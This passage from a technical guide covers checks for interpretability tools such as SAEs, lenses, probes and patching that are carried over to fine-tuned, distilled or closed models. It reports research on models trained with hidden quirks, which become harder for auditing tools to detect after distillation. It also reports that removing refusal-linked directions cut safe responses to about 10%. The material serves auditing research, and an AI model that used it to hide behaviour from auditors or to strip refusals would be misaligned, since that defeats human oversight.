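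The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount. Anyone with both sets of weights can measure this change before trying the SAE. The SAEs also failed on a few very large activations in every model, less than 1% of the total, which Kissane and colleagues left out of most results. In Mistral's chat version, nearly all of these occurred at newlines or at the token that marks the start of a text. Training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed the problem and matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

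Whether a tool transfers also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, and found that they transferred from the base to the instruction-tuned version at five of six layers but not at the deepest.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the new text. Changing the text and the model together would have made the whole increase look like an effect of fine-tuning. These figures measure only reconstruction, and a dictionary that reconstructs activations well can still have outdated labels.

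They then selected tokens where the two models' activations differed most, roughly one in seven. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the active entries were the same in both models. Selecting for difference explains some of this low overlap, but a case study on refusal is harder to explain that way. In Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 entries that responded most specifically to harmful requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two lists shared five entries. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while using the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Someone who chose entries by how they behave in the base model would have missed most of what controls refusal in the chat model.

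The opposite mistake is to treat every change in the entries as a change in the model's concepts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies ready-made SAEs to fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and argues that, because the SAE is fixed, any change must be a real shift in the model's representations. The activations must have changed, but the model may not have learned anything new about the concept an entry tracks. For example, if an entry fires above 1.0 and usually receives 0.8, adding 0.3 to every token makes it fire on most tokens. Subtracting the difference between the two models' average activations before running the SAE would test for this.

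Another option is a crosscoder, a single dictionary learned for both models (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). It avoids the transfer problem but needs activations from both models.

### Two Jacobian lenses for Gemma 4

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) shows how much the choice of lens can change a published number. Ni and Zou asked models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. Scripted agents then insisted on a wrong answer. When a model gave in, the researchers used a J-lens to check whether it still represented the right country. The score is how often the correct intermediate answer appears among the lens's top 100 tokens, minus how often an unrelated control does.

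The public J-lens for Gemma-4-E4B was fitted on the base model. A new lens, fitted on the instruction-tuned version using 100 Wikipedia passages, scored 0.237, compared with 0.105 for the public one. Both scores are clearly above zero, so the main finding holds with either lens, but the public lens detected less than half the effect that the new one did.

Fine-tuning may not account for the whole gap of 0.13, because the two lenses may also have been fitted on different text. But refitting made a much smaller difference on other models. It changed the score on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.034 to 0.024, and refits on three kinds of text changed readings on Qwen3.5-4B by about 0.02 or less.

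### Probes on distilled reasoning models

Distillation changed models more than reinforcement learning did in these studies. DeepSeek fine-tuned several base models on 800,000 samples it had curated with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to the distilled version. The table gives the AUROC and the angle by which the direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated.

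| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probes did about as well on the distilled models as on the base models. But the distilled models were slightly easier to probe, so new probes would have scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old ones. This gap doesn't show up if an old probe is compared only with its own score on the base model.

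Across the distilled and instruction-tuned models, larger rotations didn't go with larger losses when a probe was transferred. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", had rotated by similar amounts. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) similarly reports that better alignment of activations between different models didn't mean better probe transfer.

The probes' cut-off transferred less well than their ranking of prompts. The probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful with the base models, and on 38% to 68% with the distilled ones. The AUROC, which measures the ranking, changed by at most 0.042 on that prompt set. Tsatsos gave the models plain text, so the results don't cover the chat format people normally use with chat models.

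A frozen probe can work well when researchers check it first. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a truth probe on models with planted beliefs, after confirming on each model that it still separated true from false statements. The probe's average scores there were all about 0.95 or higher.

### The Model Organism Lottery

Researchers often validate tools on model organisms, which are models trained to show a hidden behaviour, or quirk. Since the researchers know the quirk, they can check whether the tool finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* how much the result depends on how the model was trained to have the quirk.

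The researchers trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, to have one of three quirks. The models gave false advice about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military. Six of the seven training methods added the quirk to a finished model. These methods used example conversations, invented documents that contained the quirk, or preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, which was meant to be more realistic, placed the quirk in less than 2.5% of the data for the model's normal preference training.

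A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four tools:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, described the difference between the quirky model and its ancestor. A second model guessed the quirk from the descriptions.
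- Steering added that difference to the quirky model's activations, and another model guessed the quirk from the resulting text.
- The logit lens and the J-lens turned the difference into tokens. Their score was the total probability of quirk-related tokens in the top 100.

The table shows the logit lens's score for the submarine quirk at the last layer of OLMo 2. It leaves out the models trained on documents, because their quirk was too easy to guess from their ordinary answers.

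| Training method | Answers with the quirk | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal preference training with the quirk included | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Added preference training, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Added preference training, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Example conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Example conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model that showed the quirk most often has the lowest score. The logit lens has no fitted parts, so fitting on the wrong model can't explain the spread. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

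Which method was easiest to interpret depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model, although the realistic method was usually among the hardest. Mixing in unrelated data, which people often expect to hide a quirk, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The quirks were much harder to find after distillation. The researchers trained 96 student models on the answers of quirky teachers, always using a different base model from the teacher's. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% in their students. When the teachers had acquired the quirk through preference training, the rate in students was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that unnatural training text leaves traces that the tools detect, while a student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers. This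 explanation is plausible but untested. The quirk remained easy to detect in students whose teachers had only been instructed to show it, although some of these students also revealed it in their answers.

Most of the successes also depended on comparing the model with its ancestor. Without that comparison, the logit lens never scored above 0.000012 at the last layer of the quirky submarine models. Auditors of a real model may not have an earlier version known to lack the behaviour.

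The J-lens and SAE results are harder to interpret because both tools were fitted on an ancestor model and not refitted on the quirky models. The researchers also tried ready-made SAEs on 12 of the Gemma models, and only one scored above the noise level on unrelated prompts (0.062, with a noise level of 0.057). A low score could mean that the quirk is hard to read or that the tool no longer fits the model.

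Success on one specially trained model is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on another, even if both have the same architecture and behaviour. A better test would train the same behaviour into models in several ways, match how often it appears in each, and include a distilled student model. The quirks tested here were harmless and the models were small, so the variation in a tool's performance could be quite different across larger models with dangerous behaviours.

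### When only a stand-in is available

Outsiders can't fit any of these tools on a closed model, so they sometimes study an open one and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The test required token probabilities from the closed models, which ruled out Claude and GPT-5.

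For each yes-or-no question about a passage, they measured how strongly a model favoured "yes":

$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in $\ell$, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. They measured agreement between two models as $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's results that the other's can account for. For a typical pair, $r^2$ was 0.718 for the predictions, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for single words. Two models can therefore make similar predictions while relying on different parts of the text.

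Part of the gap comes from pooling the questions, since two models that both answer correctly will agree strongly across a mix of yes and no questions. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions. Among the "no" questions, it was 0.407 and 0.429. The predictions were therefore less similar than the pooled figure suggested. The low agreement on deletions is still a problem because what matters in one model accounts for less than half of what matters in another.

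Attention patterns agreed closely between open models (0.904) but predicted almost nothing about the effects of deleting sentences (0.002). The two models that agreed most on those effects (0.826) were Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share an architecture.

Qwen 2.5-14B worked better as a stand-in for GPT-4o on some prompts than others. Chlenski and colleagues used it to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's overall confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where it guessed well.

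These tests compare how models respond to their input, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a probe direction or an SAE entry from the open model exists in the closed one.

### Deciding when to refit

The most useful check is to fit a new tool on a small sample from the new model and compare it with the old one. The share of performance the old tool retains is

$$\text{retained} = \frac{s_{\text{old}} - s_0}{s_{\text{new}} - s_0}$$

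where $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the two tools' scores on the new model and $s_0$ is what a useless tool would score. The public Gemma lens retained 0.105/0.237, or 44%. The old probe on the distilled Llama model retained 92%, taking 0.5 as the useless score.

Researchers should choose the measure and the refitting threshold before looking at the results. On Mistral, the base SAE retained 99.8% of the new SAE's performance on recovered loss but only 88% on explained variance. With a 90% threshold, a researcher could justify either keeping the base SAE or refitting by picking the measure afterwards.

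The threshold for refitting should also allow for chance. Fitting the new tool twice on separate samples from the same model shows how much scores vary by chance, and a gap between the old and new tools that is smaller than this variation is no reason to refit. For SAEs, this comparison should use scores rather than individual dictionary entries, because the entries also depend on the random seed.

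The test text should come from the new model, in its normal chat format. Errors should be measured separately for formatting tokens, the user's message and the model's answer, because a failure on 1% of tokens can have little effect on the average. Running the tool on the old model with the same text shows how much of any increase in error comes from the text.

The SAE features that matter most need new labels, based on text that activates them in the new model. Probes need a new cut-off, set using labelled prompts run through the new model.

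Refitting can take fairly little data. Ni and Zou's lens needed 100 passages, and Tsatsos's probes needed 450 labelled prompts. For an SAE, it makes sense to try training the old one further before training a new one from scratch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that, if the new model is a different size, an affine map between the two models' residual streams can convert the SAE's weights for use on the new model. The converted SAE also comes from another training run, so it needs the same comparison.

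## In what order should the checks be run, and what counts as failure?

It makes sense to run the checks from fastest to slowest and to stop at the first failure. A causal experiment can take days, and its result is useless if the script recorded the wrong layer.

| Step | What it tests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | The activation exists and plays the expected role | What the trained weights do with it |
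| Identity tests | The script computes the intended formula | Whether the formula suits this model |
| Positive controls | The tool finds content that is known to be there | How often it reports content that isn't |
| Negative controls | The tool reports less when there is nothing to find | Whether the model uses the content |
| Causal tests | The model's behaviour depends on what the tool reports | Other routes to the same behaviour, and other inputs |
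| State the range | Nothing new: it limits the claim to the cases tested | Everything outside the range |

Researchers should decide what counts as failure before they see any results. In an identity test, any mismatch larger than rounding error is a failure. In the later steps, a tool fails if it does no better than a matched baseline when tested on enough prompts to reveal a useful difference. Many experiments use too few prompts for that, so their verdict is "undecided".

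### Read the library's code too

Reading the model's code settles the architectural questions, such as how many states pass from one layer to the next and where the normalisation sits. The library that records the activations needs checking too, because an update can change what a script receives. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes such a change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library. Layers in Qwen and Llama models had returned a tuple, a list-like container with the activations as its first item. After the update they returned the activations directly, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. A script that took the first item used to get the activations for every prompt in the batch, but after the update it would get only those for the first prompt.

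Dumas's library tests each model as it loads, so it caught the change on the day the change came out. It checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers doesn't let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones. Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can get past them.

Some libraries rebuild each architecture in their own code, which can introduce small numerical differences from the original. TransformerLens, one of the most widely used, worked this way for years. The recommended path in version 3.0 keeps the original weights by default, so that the scores and activations match Hugging Face's. If an older result fails to replicate, the library version is worth checking before the model.

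### Identity tests on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2

An identity test uses a case where the formula has only one correct answer. *JLence*, an independent public implementation of the J-lens, runs three exact tests and one approximate test on Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B). The tests take seconds on a laptop.

The logit lens, applied to the final residual stream, has to reproduce the model's own scores. The largest difference on all four models was 0.0. This test should compare the scores, not just the token rankings. Gemma 2 passes its scores through $30\tanh(x/30)$, which turns raw scores of 60 and 30 into 28.9 and 22.8. A script that omitted this step would still rank every token correctly but would get the probabilities badly wrong.

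With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, the J-lens has to reduce to the logit lens. The largest difference was again 0.0.

The Jacobian at the final layer is also known in advance. There, a change at one position affects that position fully and no other. A prompt with $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ pairs of a starting position and an equal or later target, and in $S$ of those pairs the two positions are the same. Averaged over all pairs, the diagonal entries are therefore

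$$\frac{S}{S(S+1)/2} = \frac{2}{S+1}$$

and all the others are zero. *JLence* reproduces this pattern exactly. The small scale doesn't affect the readout, because the normalisation that follows removes it.

The approximate test compares the Jacobian with a direct measurement. It moves an activation a small step $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards along some direction, measures the change in the final layer, and divides by $2\varepsilon$. The errors were between 0.5% and 2.1%. This test also rules out a known fault on Apple hardware, where some ways of computing a Jacobian can return all zeros without raising an error.

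Rounding can make a correct lens fail the approximate test if the step is too small. On Gemma-2-9B, the error was 33% with a step of 0.001, 7% with 0.01 and 0.5% with 0.1. Smaller steps should be more accurate mathematically, but 32-bit numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart. If the true slope is 1, a step of 0.001 each way changes a sum of that size by 0.002, and rounding can distort the result by up to half. With a step of 0.1, the distortion is at most 0.5%. It is safer to try several step sizes, because an error that shrinks as the step grows points to rounding, while one that stays the same points to a bug.

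Passing these tests shows only that the code is correct. The GPT-2 lens in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* passed the same kinds of test but still did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer.

### Positive controls from published lenses and known answers

Identity tests miss some mistakes because the code correctly computes a slightly different quantity from the intended one. The code for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for 24 training checkpoints, got four conventions wrong in turn, and each wrong version returned plausible numbers. One version recorded the residual stream at a block's input instead of its output, and its lens still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B. The corrected code reached 0.9984.

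Whether 0.96 is good enough depends on how much two correct lenses differ. The same author fitted lenses to two separate samples of 25 prompts from one Olmo checkpoint, and the lenses agreed at 0.987. By that standard, 0.96 is too low to be due to chance, although the two figures come from different models. Anyone comparing lenses should first measure how much they differ by chance.

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page offers fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. A researcher can refit one of these lenses, confirm that the result matches the published version, and then run the same code on the new model.

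The next control uses a prompt with a known hidden step. *JLence* uses a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. On Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, with "France" just below it, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. On Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11 and 61 at layers 8 to 10, where the logit lens ranked it below 50,000. "France" is the more useful word to look for because it is the hidden step, whereas a lens can find "Paris" just by predicting the answer. One prompt is too few, so a real control needs a list of such questions.

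### Models with known internals

For most models, nobody knows the full computation that a tool should find. *Tracr* (2023) avoids this problem by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The researcher knows which component computes each variable and where the model stores it, so they can check whether a probe or a circuit-finding method recovers the correct answer.

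However, compiled models differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. *Tracr* tries to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program that counts "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. On a sorting program, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It stored each token's target position as a single number, where the program used a separate dimension for every position, so the compiler's labels were no longer reliable for checking a tool's answers.

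In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train ordinary transformers to follow a known program. During training, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the program and the transformer, and penalise any difference between the results. They also swap activations in components that should play no part in the computation, and penalise any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, those components often ended up contributing to the computation.

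Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 models to compare five ways of finding circuits. A method that tests connections by patching them one at a time clearly beat one that learns which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). Plain gradient estimates did poorly, while estimates using integrated gradients were close to the best, which fits the saturation problem with single gradients. But each model performs a single small task, and the researchers say that such models have too few features to show superposition. The models are therefore of little use for testing whether an SAE achieves its main purpose.

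Researchers can also plant artificial pathways in an existing model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) does this in GPT-2 small and three larger models to test whether a causal intervention gets the right answer through the wrong mechanism. In the GPT-2 experiments, each configuration has 24 planted units, and some configurations have no active pathway, so they serve as negative controls. Models like these could be used to check for the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

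*Tracr* calls success on compiled models a minimum bar, not a full validation. Failure is harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to follow hidden decision rules, argue that a method which struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to manage a real audit. That holds only if the setting is easier for the tool. An SAE looks for features that share dimensions, so a compiled model whose features don't share dimensions is a strange test for it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which proposes a way of designing interpretability measurements, cautions that its own planted test assumes that interactions are sparse and that the list of candidates includes the right ones. These assumptions may not hold for a natural mechanism.

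### What an empty readout means

Suppose a lens finds no country at layer 10 when the prompt mentions the Colosseum. The layer may not represent Italy, it may represent Italy in a form that the lens can't read, or the script may have a bug.

The identity tests and a published reference come first, because a bug can affect every later test. A probe can then help distinguish the other two causes. The researcher trains it to predict the country from activations on some landmarks, then tests it on others. If it predicts Italy for the Leaning Tower of Pisa after training on the Colosseum and the Trevi Fountain, the layer probably represents the country.

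| Cause | Identity tests and published reference | Probe on new landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | At least one usually fails | Not worth running yet |
| Content in another format | Pass | Succeeds |
| No content | Pass | Fails |

Patching can usefully supplement the probe but can't replace it. If replacing the activation with one from an Eiffel Tower prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the layer carries information that determines the answer. But that information could be the landmark's name, and later layers might work out the country from it.

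"No content" is always the weakest of the three verdicts, because a probe can also fail when it has too few examples, when the representation isn't linear, or when the model stores the country at a different token.

### Negative controls, and how many prompts they need

Each tool needs a test case where it should find nothing, such as a copy of the model with random weights, a control task for a probe, or prompts unrelated to the concept. Common tokens may score well even on the unrelated prompts, which is worth checking.

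Negative controls also test the score itself. For the Olmo lenses, the Jacobian of the trained model and that of a randomly initialised one had a cosine similarity of 0.509. The similarity was this high because both Jacobians contain the identity matrix, since the residual stream carries every vector forward unchanged, whatever the weights are. Subtracting the identity matrix reduced the similarity to 0.008.

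A gap between the tool and its baseline also has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose a lens finds the hidden concept on 40 of 100 prompts, and a random baseline finds it on 35 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.07$$

The observed difference of 0.05 is smaller than one standard error. The result is inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.18, so the lens could be noticeably worse than random or much better. With about 750 prompts per condition, a difference of 0.05 would equal two standard errors. About 1,500 per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

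Running the lens and the baseline on the same prompts usually takes fewer prompts. Suppose both succeed on 33 of the 100 prompts, the lens alone succeeds on 7 and the baseline alone on 2. The totals are still 40 and 35, but the standard error of the difference falls to 0.03. But they disagree on only nine prompts, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

Searching many layers makes false positives more likely. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing at any one layer, it has an 87% chance of passing at at least one of 40 independent layers. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another avoids the problem.

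### Causal tests with matched controls

A causal test needs a control that receives the same edit. *JLence* swapped the J-lens direction for France with the one for China in the middle layers. On all the models reported, the answers changed together, with the capital becoming Beijing and the continent becoming Asia. But the swap no longer looks successful when the same edit is applied to questions about Germany, which it should leave unchanged.

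| Model | Effect of the France–China swap on Germany's capital |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Berlin" falls from 0.48 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Beijing" stays at about 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | "Berlin" at 0.58 gives way to "Beijing" at 0.72 |

The edit changed Gemma's output about Germany's capital at least as strongly as its output about France's, so the direction seems to represent something like "European country". It is still useful for steering, but calling it the model's representation of France would be wrong.

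An edit also needs a random control of the same size. Removing 40 J-lens directions from the same Gemma model lowered its score on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 31.8%, so most of the damage may come from how much was removed, not which directions. *JLence* used a fixed set of directions, while Anthropic chose them separately for each input, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's results on Claude. Barez and colleagues recommend random controls of matched size both for tests that remove the chosen components and for tests that keep only those components. They also suggest measuring the edit's effect on behaviours it shouldn't change, as the Germany questions do.

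After the causal tests, the researcher can state where the tool is valid. For a lens, this means specifying the layers, token positions and kinds of text. Barez and colleagues give the useful range of the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Past that range, the lens's words move closer to the model's output.

### A worked example

This example uses an imaginary chat model with 40 layers, four residual streams that mix, and routed experts. Its base model has a public J-lens, a public SAE and a probe for harmful requests. The results below are invented, but each follows a pattern from an earlier section.

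The code shows an extra axis for the streams and a merge after the last layer. A standard library may need adapting. Dumas's library, as described in 2025, requires a plain list of layers, each with one attention block and one feedforward block, and doesn't yet give access to the router's scores. The first version of the script reads only stream 0, so it fails the last-layer identity test because the script's scores don't match the model's. After the researcher merges the streams as the model does, the scores match to within rounding error. Applying the write weights and later mixers to each block's output and summing the results also reproduces the final state.

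The researcher then runs 200 questions with a known hidden step, in the model's normal chat format, and the other controls for each tool.

| Tool | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Finds the hidden concept on 3% of questions before layer 31 and 55% after it | Use from layer 31 onward |
| Tuned lens | Shows the final answer early and almost never the hidden step | Use only to find where the answer becomes predictable |
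| J-lens | The base model's lens keeps 45% of the score of a new one | Refit on chat text, then use at layers 16 to 34 to suggest hypotheses |
| Probe | Ranks prompts as well as a new probe but flags 40% of harmless ones | Keep the direction and set a new cut-off |
| SAE | Barely beats a frozen-decoder baseline trained on the chat model | Reject, and try further training |
| Activation patching | Patching one stream does little, but patching all four changes the answer | Use on all four streams together, and record which experts run |
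| Gradient estimates | Agree with real patches unless the patch changes the choice of experts | Use to screen components, then confirm with real patches |
| Steering | Beats 50 random vectors, but perplexity climbs at high strengths | Use at low strengths only |

The rejected SAE shows why the steps are in this order. Its vectors had the right length and its labels looked sensible, so no check before the negative controls would have ruled it out. The J-lens decision covers only short English questions with one hidden step, so interpreting an empty readout on a long coding task would require a separate positive control.

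### Should papers have to report their assumptions?

Two 2026 proposals would make some of this reporting standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) borrows the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. A patching experiment shows that the output changed, but it supports a claim about the mechanism only under further assumptions, such as that the patch didn't activate a normally dormant route.

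They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section and explain how the conclusions change if they fail. For each core assumption, authors would run a test, analyse what happens if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers they picked to cover different methods. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them partly. None included a test that could have proved the claim wrong, and only three gave even a partial analysis of how sensitive their conclusions were. A second audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but this adds very little evidence because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text.

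Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the strength of each claim with the strength of its evidence. They use three levels: two things occur together, changing one changes the other, and a particular output would have been different if a particular activation had been different. They judged that 53.5% of 185 claims from 50 papers could be read as stronger than the method allowed.

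That figure depends heavily on who judges the papers. The main annotator was Claude Opus 4.5 with human oversight. When the same model used a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%, and with other models it ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The rules are also inconsistent about the word "encodes". The audit places it at the highest level, so a probing paper that uses it counts as overclaiming, but the paper's own checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest level. The audit is good evidence that the field's vocabulary is loose, but "about half" is only a rough estimate.

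For the checklist, authors state what they measured, the level of their evidence, the level of their claim, and whether the two levels match. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tried, and the models and tasks the result applies to.

Barez and colleagues propose a broader evaluation covering five qualities, but concede that running all of it may take too many resources for large studies and that many pass marks have no theoretical basis. The objection about resources is stronger against compulsory testing than against disclosure. Lin and Liu would accept a statement of what would count against an assumption, which takes almost no effort to write.

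Another objection is that the section would become a formality, with the same paragraph copied from paper to paper. Lin and Liu raise this objection and reply that reviewers should learn to tell substance from boilerplate. This may be difficult, since the two coders in their own audit agreed only weakly on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The rule also covers only papers that use causal language, so an author could avoid it by writing "is associated with" and letting readers infer causation.

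Asking papers to report results as well as assumptions would make boilerplate harder to write. A paper could report, for instance, that the last-layer mismatch was zero, that the lens found the hidden concept on 118 of 200 questions and an unrelated word on 9, and that the tests covered only layers 16 to 34. Those numbers take a minute to write down once the tests have run, and an author can't copy them from a paper about another model.
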